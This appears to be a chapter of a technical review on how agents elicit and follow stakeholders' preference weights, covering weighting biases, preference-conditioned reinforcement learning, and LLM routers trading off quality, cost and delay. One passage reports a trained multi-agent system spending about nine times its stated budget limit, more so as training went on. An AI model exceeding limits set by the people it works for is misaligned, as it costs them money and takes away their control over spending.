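An interviewer can ask about quality as one item or as several, such as accuracy, readability and sourcing. The total weight on quality should be the same either way. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

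One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs build a correction on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Suppose a stakeholder's true weight on quality is 0.5, but their answers move only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With three items, the weight on quality starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.42. If the interviewer splits quality into three parts, there are five items, and the parts' combined weight starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.55. In the running example, the agent switches from the cheap plan A to the expensive plan C at about 0.53, so the split alone would change its plan from A to C. The same could happen if somebody asks a stakeholder to weight the lines of a rubric that has eight lines on quality and one on cost.

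Pöyhönen warns that group averages can mislead about how splitting an objective into parts changes its weight. In one comparison, an objective with four parts had an average weight of 0.64 when people weighted the parts, and about half when they weighted the objective as a whole. One participant in that average gave it nearly the same weight both ways (0.79 and 0.77). For other individuals, splitting an objective lowered its weight. So an agent can't correct one stakeholder's answers by subtracting the average bias.

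Evidence from real decisions is less direct. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy projects. Their findings mostly agreed with the laboratory work, and they concluded that how analysts arrange objectives can substantially influence the weights. They found no evidence that people give every objective equal weight, which suggests that any tendency towards equal weights is only partial. But the projects differed in much more than their lists of objectives, and nobody asked the same people to weight a different list.

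### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a more serious inconsistency, in which people rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. One pair was a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately.

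| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of occasions on which people made that choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness alone could produce this pattern. They assumed that each person has one true favourite in each pair and sometimes misreports it, but no error rates fitted the results.

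Their explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards too little, which favours the long shot. Choosing has no such starting point. In the second experiment, people chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet carried the larger loss. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on prices, so the same people in effect gave possible losses more weight when choosing than when pricing.

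A manager agent may therefore get different weights on cost by asking "How much would you pay for the better report?" than by asking "Which of these two reports do you want?" Choices between plans are probably the better guide if the stakeholder will have to accept or reject whole plans, but the prices they state may be better if the job is to set a budget.

### Which corrections work

Marttunen and colleagues report that splitting bias has appeared even when experimenters told participants to avoid it. One of the studies they cite, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), tested instruction and training on students and local residents in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Some of the students treated the task as a calculation and tried to minimize the bias, which makes the numbers more consistent but not necessarily closer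 to what the students cared about. In a separate small experiment, Pöyhönen found that learning how the weighting method works can reduce the biases, but called the result preliminary.

Changing the procedure has worked better, as with swing and trade-off questions. It has also helped with the curve that shows how value rises along a single scale. Analysts often find this curve by asking which level lies halfway in value between two others and suggesting a starting point for the answer. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), an experiment with 320 people, the starting point changed the curves and the overall value of the options. Removing the starting point or countering it with an opposing one reduced the effect.

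Confronting people with the contradiction can also lead them to change their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people who had played for real money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them by repeatedly selling them one bet, swapping it for the other and buying that back for less. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. The interviewers pushed harder and harder, so some of the nine may have given in without discovering what they really preferred.

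All these tests share a limitation that Marttunen and colleagues point out. When two methods give different weights, nobody knows which set is closer to the person's true opinion. Researchers can show that a correction makes answers agree with each other or with the theory, but they have no independent measure of the true weights to check the answers against.

### Noise, haste and real change

Repeating a question tests whether the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still depend on how the question is asked. In a Lichtenstein and Slovic interview transcript, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. Yet he had priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet. An agent that used only one of these methods would have seen consistent answers and become confident in a ranking that the other method contradicted.

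Ordinary inconsistency can also look like a change of mind, as in the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues. Suppose each reading of the stated quality weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two readings of an unchanged weight will then differ by more than 0.15 about 29 per cent of the time, so a move from 0.3 to 0.45 is weak evidence of change. If the agent averages four independent readings on each occasion, the two averages for an unchanged weight will differ by that much only about 3 per cent of the time.

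The agent can estimate the size of the error by repeating some questions within one sitting, when the stakeholder's priorities have had little time to change. If answers a month apart differ no more than answers an hour apart, there is no sign that the priorities have changed. The repeated questions should look different from the originals, because people may remember their earlier answers, which makes the error look smaller than it is.

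Time pressure can shift the estimated weights even if it only makes people careless. For example, a stakeholder with a quality weight of 0.3 chooses plan A over plan C about 85 per cent of the time when their reliability β is 5, but about 67 per cent of the time if haste lowers β to 2. An agent that still assumes a β of 5 would conclude that the quality weight had risen to 0.44. Haste might also make people consider fewer objectives, which would change the weights they act on. To distinguish these effects from a new priority, the agent would have to ask again when the stakeholder has time.

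### Teaching people to answer the way the algorithm expects

Researchers usually respond to such errors by building a better model of how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour, and the learning algorithm must assume some rule that connects those comparisons to a reward.

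This research covers two main rules for how people choose between stretches of behaviour. Under the partial-return rule, people prefer the stretch that has collected more reward so far. Under the regret rule, they prefer the one that gives up less compared with the best possible decisions. Suppose one worker has finished two easy pages of a report, while another has spent the same time gathering the data for all of it. The partial-return rule favours the first worker, but the regret rule may favour the second.

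Participants learned the point values in a simple driving game, so the researchers knew the true reward. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The first intervention displayed each route's score under the target rule, and the second trained people to compute and use that score. The third only changed the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's answers matched the target rule.

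| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | 39–42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Scores displayed | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
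| New question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the scores requires already knowing the reward, so only training and rewording are usable in practice. In most conditions, rewards learned from the altered answers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. The clearest exception was training people in the partial-return rule within the same game, which made the learned rewards worse. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither of two new questions significantly moved answers towards the rule it targeted, and one moved them towards the other rule.

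The groups were small, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate data point, even when several came from the same person. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of attention and understanding. In the first training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the regret rule, so some of the difference between those groups could come from who remained.

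Whether this counts as better measurement depends on whether people can express what they care about under the rule. Telling people which convention to use is acceptable in itself. Swing weighting does the same when it tells people to think about ranges, and an algorithm that knows the convention can interpret the answers correctly. In the driving game, the convention could not distort anyone's values because the researchers had supplied them. But people in the first training experiment also rated, from 1 to 7, how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for partial return, so many people in the partial-return group were answering by a rule they only partly accepted.

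That gap would matter with a real stakeholder. A manager who has learned to judge only the pages delivered so far can no longer tell the agent that the groundwork was worth doing, so the manager's answers would fit the algorithm better but reflect less of what the manager wanted. A fair test would be to let the agent act on the learned weights and see whether the manager, judging without that rule, still approves of the results.

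### From the laboratory to a manager's desk

Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of how a question is asked. If the researcher changes only the range, the list of objectives or the form of the answer, any systematic change in the weights must result from that change. So stated weights are not simply measurements of a fixed quantity in the person's head.

The experiments are much less informative about how large the errors would be for a manager setting priorities for real work. Most participants were students who faced hypothetical decisions with only a few objectives. They often had more training with numbers than the general public, and perhaps less reason to think hard about their answers. A manager knows the work and has to live with the result, which should reduce errors, but real money did not eliminate preference reversals. Real projects also have more objectives to confuse,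 with an average of about 15 detailed objectives in the 61 projects that Marttunen and colleagues studied.

Pöyhönen also notes that most experiments record an answer and stop, whereas in practice an analyst can show people what their weights imply and let them reconsider. A manager agent could do this by showing the manager the plan that the weights select alongside the runner-up. If the manager prefers the runner-up, either the weights or that preference needs reconsidering. Some managers will defend both, as the two gamblers did who stood by both of their answers.

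## Experiments in which the agent is told the weights

Even if a stakeholder tells the agent to give quality a weight of 0.6 and never changes that weight, the agent may not act on it. Training provides limited experience, so the agent may handle some weights well and others badly, or ignore them altogether. Experimenters can test for this by giving the agent the weights, so that it doesn't have to discover them, and checking whether its behaviour changes when the weights do.

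### One policy for many sets of weights

A designer could train a separate policy for every set of weights, but a stakeholder might ask for any of infinitely many. A preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as an input, alongside its observation of the situation, so that one policy covers many trade-offs. Training usually works like this:

1. The training program draws a random set of weights for an episode.
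2. The agent acts with those weights as part of its input, and the environment returns a separate score for each objective.
3. The program combines the scores using the same weights, and adjusts the policy so that actions with a high total become more likely when those weights appear again.

After training, a user can enter new weights, even halfway through a task, without retraining the agent. Researchers were studying agents for changing preferences by 2005. Axel Abels and colleagues applied deep neural networks to the problem in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a network that takes the current weights as an input.

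The usual measures of success do not show whether such an agent follows its weights. One of them, hypervolume, measures the range of score combinations that the agent's results match or beat, regardless of which weights produced them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than agents that received them. In a version of the game Snake, an ordinary agent had a hypervolume of 1.17, against 1.02 for one that received the weights. In a multiplayer battle game, the figures were 1.33 and 0.37.

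They propose measuring controllability, the degree to which a change in the weights produces the intended change in behaviour. They ran each agent with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and, for each objective, calculated the correlation between the runs' ranking by weight and their ranking by score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

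| Game | Objective | Correlation between weight and score |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating the remains of dead snakes | −0.66 |
| Battle game | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Battle game | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Battle game | Attacking towers | 0.06 |

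The Tetris agent's behavior roughly matched its weights. When the experimenters shifted the weight mid-game from combinations and fast drops to rotation alone, the agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short lag. In Snake, however, the agent scored lower on eating remains when that objective had a higher weight.

An agent that always found the best policy for its weights could not behave like that. If one weight rises and the others shrink in proportion, the new total is a weighted average of the old total and the favoured objective. The old policy had the highest old total, so another policy can beat it only by scoring higher on the favoured objective. In the running example, raising the quality weight can move the agent from plan A to plan C, but never from C to A. The Snake agent had therefore failed to learn the best policy for at least some weights, and de las Heras Molins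 and colleagues suspect a flaw in the design of its rewards. The correlations near zero are harder to interpret, because an objective may already be at its maximum for most weights. Each result comes from one agent, the best of 30 training runs, so the table does not show how often training produces an agent that follows its weights.

### How training can narrow the range

A preference-conditioned agent has to learn many behaviours from the same experience, so designers look for ways to reuse it. One way is hindsight relabelling, which was first used for agents that try to reach a place. If an agent heads for the door and ends up at the window, the training program stores the attempt a second time as a success at reaching the window. Some researchers have applied the idea to weights. If an agent with a quality weight of 0.6 produces cheap, poor work, the program stores the attempt as though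 the weights had favoured low cost.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) argue in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the analogy is weak. Any place an agent reaches is a valid goal, but a trade-off it happens to produce may not be a good response to any set of weights. For example, a simulated hopping robot that must balance speed against energy use may fall over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling then trains it as though someone had chosen weights that call for this behaviour.

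Bonin and colleagues tested four training algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly with robots. Relabelling harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved it in one. In those 19, the agent trained with relabelling performed more than 10 per cent worse than the agent trained without it on an average of 69 per cent of possible weights. It had learned to serve the few trade-offs it happened to reach and had stopped serving most of the others. The training error would not have revealed this, because the harmed agents' value estimates fitted the relabelled data especially well.

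Their remedy is to move the stored weights only a quarter of the way towards the trade-off the agent achieved. If the agent received weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for cheapness, speed and quality, and its work corresponds to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the program stores 0.3, 0.225 and 0.475. This cut the share of abandoned weights from 69 to 6 per cent and repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations, though it made one previously unaffected combination worse. The agents without relabelling also took weights as an input, so relabelling caused the harm, not preference-conditioning itself.

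The experiments also turned up a simpler mistake that matters for any agent that has to save money. The standard form of relabelling replaces negative scores with zero before it works out the new weights. Designers often record costs as negative numbers, so the relabelled weights could never favour a low cost. On one of the robot tasks, correcting this removed the harm entirely. (The 19 harmed combinations are those that remained after the correction.)

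### Routers with explicit weights

A router sends each request to one of several models or tools, as ChatGPT's router does. Its task is simpler than a robot's, since it usually makes one decision per request, and its reward often states the weights openly. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, give this reward with default weights for a commercial router:

reward = 1.0 × quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × delay − penalties

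Quality runs from 0 to 1. Cost and delay are fractions of caps that the operator sets, and neither can exceed 1. The penalty is 0.5 if the provider rejects the request because of a rate limit and 0.3 if the output has the wrong format.

Suppose the operator sets the caps at 2 cents and 10 seconds, and the router can make either of two calls.

| Call | Quality | Cost | Delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
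| Small model | 0.70 | 0.5 cents | 2 seconds | 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54 |
| Large model | 0.91 | 3 cents | 5 seconds | 0.91 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36 |

The router picks the small model. If the large model's price rises to 30 cents, its reward stays at 0.36 because its cost was already over the cap. On a hard request where the small model's quality falls to 0.3, the small model's reward is only 0.14, so the router calls the large one whether it costs 3 cents or 30. The router will spend at most 0.05 cents more for an extra 0.01 of quality when costs are below the cap, but will spend any amount more for it when choosing between two models that both exceed the cap.

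The cap stops a single unusually large bill from overwhelming everything else the router has learned. But an operator who cares about large bills has to set the cap above the highest price they would accept, or keep more expensive models out of the pool. Raising the cap changes the cost scale, so the cost weight would have to rise too.

Bao and colleagues tested the router on 8,400 benchmark questions with ten models to choose from. It answered 75.5 per cent correctly at $1.00 per thousand questions. Sending everything to one cheap model, DeepSeek-chat, gave 70.3 per cent at $0.10. Whether about five extra percentage points are worth ten times the money depends on the operator's priorities. The test provides little evidence about the weight on speed, because Bao and colleagues counted delay and penalties as zero unless they had measured them. When the experimenters paraphrased a question,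 the router switched models 16.7 per cent of the time, a weakness that no choice of weights would fix. A rule for near-ties cut this to 2.4 per cent but slightly lowered the benchmark's combined score for accuracy and cost.

OrcaRouter learns from rewards that already contain the weights, so a user cannot simply enter new ones for each request. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is preference-conditioned, meaning that it takes two weights, one on quality and one on cost, as input along with the request. It was trained on randomly drawn weights and learned only from the result of the model it chose, as a router in use would have to.

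When Wei and colleagues raised the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8, average spending fell about fivefold and scores declined gradually, so the router responded to its weights in the intended direction. Its task was easy because it made one decision per request, had two objectives, and chose among models that differed greatly in price. Falling costs do not show that it chose the best model at each setting. The benchmark logs how every candidate performed on each question, so one could use the same data to calculate regret at every weight. That would be a stricter test than the averages Wei and colleagues report.

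### Adding against multiplying

Even when an agent follows its weights exactly, its choices depend on whether the reward adds the scores or multiplies them. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, study routers that choose among several providers of the same tool, such as three web-search services. A common reward for such a router is:

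reward = α × quality − (1 − α) × delay

With α = 0.4, a provider that responds instantly with a quality of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A provider with a quality of 0.65 and the maximum delay gets 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.6 = −0.34. The router therefore prefers the fast provider, although its answers are nearly worthless.

The fault could lie in the weight of 0.4 rather than in addition, since any α above about 0.65 puts the better provider first. Chu and colleagues tried higher weights on a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The three providers were right 64, 52 and 12 per cent of the time, and the worst of them was fast. A simple additive router averaged about 43 per cent, and the router that Chu and colleagues propose averaged 60. With α raised to 0.9, the simple router reached 56.5 per cent and a more capable additive router, which takes the content of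 each question into account, reached 58.9, leaving them 3.3 and 0.8 points behind the proposed router. Most of the simple router's original deficit therefore came from the weight, and at most a small part came from adding.

Their proposed router scores each provider by this formula instead:

score = quality / (1 + delay / reference delay)

If the slow provider's delay equals the reference delay, the slow provider scores 0.65 / 2 = 0.325 and the instant provider scores 0.1. A worthless answer now scores near zero however fast it arrives. Speed can still make up for lower quality. For example, an instant provider with a quality of 0.4 would outrank the slow one. Ranking providers by this score gives the same order as adding the logarithm of quality and minus the logarithm of (1 + delay / reference delay) with equal weights. The reference delay and the shape of the curves now set the trade-off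 between quality and speed, instead of the weight.

A stakeholder who wants faster answers would therefore have to lower the reference delay. On the web-search services, Chu and colleagues varied it from 750 to 3,000 milliseconds, and the average delay stayed between 432 and 439 milliseconds. They present this as a sign that the method is not sensitive to the setting. This helps when nobody knows the right value, but it also means the setting gave the stakeholder almost no control over speed on these services.

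Multiplication can also enforce a budget. Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, train a small language model to answer mathematics problems itself or consult three stronger models, which charge different prices. The reward is 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 for anything else, which is the same as multiplying a score for correctness by a score for staying within budget. The prompt names the budget as low, medium or high, and each level has its own limit during training. On a test set of 500 problems, the results were:

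| Budget level | Limit per problem in training | Average spending per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 cents | 0.93 cents | 90.0% |
| Medium | 0.6 cents | 1.25 cents | 94.0% |
| High | $1,000 | 1.17 cents | 95.8% |

At the low level, the system spent about nine times its limit on average, and it spent more at the medium level than at the high level. A few very expensive problems can raise an average, so many problems may have stayed within the limit. It was possible to obey the limit, since the cheapest of the three stronger models, GPT-4.1-nano, solved 81.6 per cent of the same problems on its own at about 0.04 cents each.

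The reward may be part of the explanation. A correct answer that exceeds the budget earns 0, the same as a cheap wrong answer, so the reward gives the system no incentive to save money on a problem it can't solve cheaply. Spending less than the limit earns nothing extra either. OrcaRouter's reward does the opposite, penalising every cent spent up to the cap and none beyond it. Jin and colleagues also found that their system exceeded the limit more often as training went on, because it learned to consult the stronger models more.

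In a version with one expensive expert, an explicit rule worked better than the reward. The prompt forbade the small model to consult the expert at the low level, and the model never did so during training. When the prompt only encouraged it to avoid the expert, it still learned to consult the expert occasionally. A principal with a firm spending limit should therefore state it as a rule, and preferably have the surrounding software enforce it.

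### When the weights do not steer the training

Unlike a router, which chooses among existing models, an agent that produces the work itself has to learn how to improve each objective, so the weights can fail in another way. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev trained two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic checks scored each diagram on whether it followed the notation's rules, how readable it was, and how closely its content matched a reference diagram.

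One version of the reward gave the three scores equal weights. Three other versions each gave one score a weight of 0.6 and the remaining two scores 0.2 each. Both language models had learned from example diagrams before this training began. The table gives their average scores on 105 new descriptions, leaving out invalid diagrams.

| Emphasis of the weights | Qwen: rules | Qwen: readability | Qwen: content | Llama: rules | Llama: readability | Llama: content |
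|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal) | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Rules | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 |
| Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 |
| Content | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 |

All three emphases made Qwen's diagrams more readable than equal weights. Emphasising content improved readability the most but made the content worse. Rule-following fell clearly under two of the emphases. Llama scored lower with each emphasis on the criterion that the weights favoured. Changing equal weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 raises one weight and shrinks the others in proportion, so an agent that fully maximised its reward could not have scored lower on the favoured criterion.

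A designer can tell bad weights from bad training by scoring each trained agent with the other agents' rewards. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the Qwen trained on those weights earns 0.2 × 0.816 + 0.2 × 0.962 + 0.6 × 0.548 = 0.684. The Qwen trained on equal weights earns 0.702. The Llama trained to follow the rules earns 0.684 by its own reward, while the equal-weight Llama earns 0.861 by that same reward. In both cases, a better policy for the stated weights existed than the one training produced.

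Rombach and colleagues offer two reasons. First, a language model can always make a diagram more readable by simplifying it, but it must understand the description to match the content. Second, the training method learns by comparing four attempts at the same description, so if one score dominates the reward and the attempts hardly differ on it, the comparison is mostly noise.

They conclude that equal weights should be the default, but the evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. They also ran the equal-weight reward through a second, mathematically equivalent program. Starting from a Llama model that had not learned from example diagrams, the two programs produced average rule scores of 0.84 and 0.66, so training runs can differ widely even with the same reward. From that starting point, each reward that emphasized one target scored higher on that target than the weaker equal-weight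 run did. The study shows that weights can fail to steer training, but not that a stakeholder who cares most about content should ask for equal weights.

### Weights that exist to help the training

Some methods deliberately change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* describes one for cases where nobody has stated a preference. The method trains a language model to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, starting from equal weights. At each step, it estimates how much training on each objective would help with all of them, multiplies that objective's weight by a factor that grows with the estimate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, factors of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 would turn three equal weights into 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27.

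In the experiment, the weight on brevity soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The weight fell because the model learned to be brief quickly and further training effort was more useful elsewhere, not because anyone had decided that brevity mattered less. An auditor would be wrong to read the final weights as a record of the stakeholder's priorities, especially since this model gave the shortest answers of the four models below.

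| Weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

In the first three rows, the fixed weights made little difference. Halving the weight on accuracy left it almost unchanged, and the model with more weight on brevity gave slightly longer answers. With a different learning-rate schedule, answers became shorter as the weight on brevity rose, from 701 to 650 tokens, again without hurting accuracy. The objectives barely conflicted for this model, so it could improve on all of them at once, largely regardless of the weights.

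The same paper offers another method for stakeholders who have stated their weights. It keeps the ratios between the weights unchanged and multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor when the latest version of the model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched or beat.

The researchers also tested their methods on two language models whose shorter answers were less accurate, and the methods gained little. When brevity and accuracy conflict, somebody has to say how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer, and weights chosen to speed up learning do not contain that information.

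## Experiments in which the agent must find out the weights

Most stakeholders will not give the agent a set of weights, so it has to infer them from evidence. Researchers have built agents that use answers to questions, choices between finished pieces of work, and the agent's own results. Such evidence can reveal a stakeholder's weights only if it would have been different for a stakeholder with different preferences.

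### Asking before the work starts

*ARCANE* describes a manager agent that questions a stakeholder and then writes a rubric for the worker who will do the task. The rubric's weights add up to 1. An automatic check scores the work from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the manager estimates the stakeholder's utility as:

estimated utility = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₘ × scoreₘ

Code checks simple criteria, such as whether the file has the right format, and a language model judges others, such as whether the tone is professional. The worker, GPT-5 in the reported experiments, reads the rubric along with the task. The stakeholder can also read the rubric and change a weight without retraining the manager.

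The manager has to pay for its questions:

charge = log(1 + 0.1 × easy + 0.5 × medium + hard) / log 16

Here "easy", "medium" and "hard" are the numbers of questions of each difficulty. Training subtracts 0.05 times this charge from the utility of the finished work, so one hard question lowers the utility by 0.0125 and fifteen lower it by 0.05. Each further question lowers it by less than the one before, though a busy person might mind each further question more.

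*ARCANE* also puts the penalty at roughly 18 per cent of the reward for one question and 60 per cent for ten, which fits the formula only without the factor of 0.05. In the running example, a truthful answer about the quality weight was worth 0.125. The manager should clearly ask if the penalty for a hard question is 0.0125, but should guess if the factor is dropped and the penalty rises to 0.25.

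Training has two stages. In the first, the manager, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, learns to imitate example conversations and the rubrics they lead to. Another language model wrote the stakeholder's side of these conversations. The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The manager talks to a simulated stakeholder about a task.
2. It writes four different rubrics, and the worker does the task once under each.
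3. The training program scores the four results by the stakeholder's true utility, minus the charges.
4. It makes rubrics more likely if their results scored above the average of the four, and less likely if they scored below.

In the published pseudocode, the manager produces all four rubrics from the same conversation, so the penalty for asking questions lowers their scores equally and doesn't affect how they compare. This comparison would improve the manager's rubrics without teaching it when to stop asking. However, the researchers report that changing the penalty's weight shifted the balance between utility and burden, so the code they ran may have worked differently.

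The researchers took 219 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work such as spreadsheets and reports. They used 175 for training and 44 for testing. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, usually with 9 to 12 criteria, and the rubric served as the stakeholder's true utility. The table gives the average true utility on the test tasks. With eight attempts, the manager submits the one it rates highest.

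| Guidance for the worker | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric after supervised training | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| True rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the fully trained manager achieved about 70 per cent of the gain that the true rubric made possible. Its rubric helped more in choosing among drafts than in guiding the worker, since a single attempt improved by only 0.04. (An appendix defines the main measure as the highest true score among the attempts, which would involve no choice by the manager. But then the worker without a rubric should also have improved with eight attempts, and it didn't.)

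Reinforcement learning had an uneven advantage over supervised training. The fully trained manager did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19, but it performed better overall in a statistical test that accounts for the size of the differences (p = 0.018).

The researchers also tested whether the managers ranked eight drafts in the same order as the true rubric. Their measure, NDCG, is 1 for a perfect order and penalises mistakes near the top most heavily. An untrained manager that never spoke to the stakeholder scored 0.80, the manager with supervised training 0.81, and the fully trained one 0.87. These numbers are high partly because even a random order scores well on NDCG. It would average about 0.80 if the true scores of the eight drafts were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and higher if the spread were narrower. The untrained manager may therefore have ranked the drafts no better than chance.

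Results also varied by type of work. The ranking score rose by 12.5 per cent on legal and compliance tasks and by 11.5 per cent on content and communication, but fell by 8.1 per cent on operational tasks. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning helps most when quality is subjective and has many parts. There were only 44 test tasks in total, so each of these figures is based on a small number of tasks.

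### What the manager learned from the stakeholder

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the conversation. The manager that had no conversation was also untrained, so either difference could explain its lower score. A trained manager might write good rubrics without asking anything, because the experts all followed the same guidelines, which told them to give 20 to 30 per cent of the weight to basic structure, 40 to 50 to correctness and 20 to 30 to polish. A simple test, still missing, would be to give the fully trained manager the same tasks with no conversation, or with answers from a stakeholder who has different priorities, and see whether its rubrics get worse.

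*ARCANE*'s design uses the right kind of evidence, since a stakeholder's answers depend on what the stakeholder wants. But the experiment replaced the stakeholder with a program that answers in line with the expert's rubric. This program has definite weights and does not show the effects of range and wording that psychologists found in people. Training also requires scoring finished work by the stakeholder's true utility, so a company that wanted to train such a manager for its own staff would first have to get rubrics, ratings or comparisons from them for many tasks.

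The true utility is a weighted rubric, so the experiment assumes that the stakeholder's preferences are additive. In an example rubric for a healthcare finance report, matching the revenue totals to the source earns 20 points out of 100, so a report with the wrong revenue and no other fault would score 80. Many finance directors would reject that report outright, but a stakeholder in this experiment could hold that view only if the points happened to express it. The results therefore show how well a manager can recover a stakeholder's preferences when they are a weighted sum.

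The consultation also happens only once, before work starts. If the stakeholder's priorities change after seeing a first draft, the manager keeps using the old rubric until someone edits it. The researchers leave revising the rubric during the work to future studies.

### Learning from choices between answers

A stakeholder who struggles to describe a trade-off may still find it easy to choose between two results. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) uses such choices to personalise a router that sends requests to either a large, expensive language model or a small, cheap one. A new user sees both models' answers to a few requests and picks the better deal based on quality and price. The preferences are implicit only in that the user never states a weight.

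The router turns each choice into a short list of numbers and averages the lists. It then uses the average, together with the text of each new request, to pick a model. To make this work after only a few choices, Zeng and colleagues use meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the system can adapt quickly to a new one. Here each task is a simulated user with a particular weight w, whose score for an answer is:

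score = w × quality − (1 − w) × price

Quality and price are both on standardised scales. Suppose the large model's answer is better by 0.3 and more expensive by 0.2. The user prefers it if 0.3w is greater than 0.2(1 − w), which means w is above 0.4. If the user chooses the cheaper answer, the agent learns that w is below 0.4, and choices on other requests show whether w is above or below other values.

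In their main tests, which used ten levels of preference, Zeng and colleagues compared the router's decisions with those of an ideal router that had the user's score for every answer. About six choices were enough for good performance, and agreement with the ideal router levelled off at around 86 per cent after 18 choices. The improvement with more choices is evidence that the router was learning about the user as well as about the requests.

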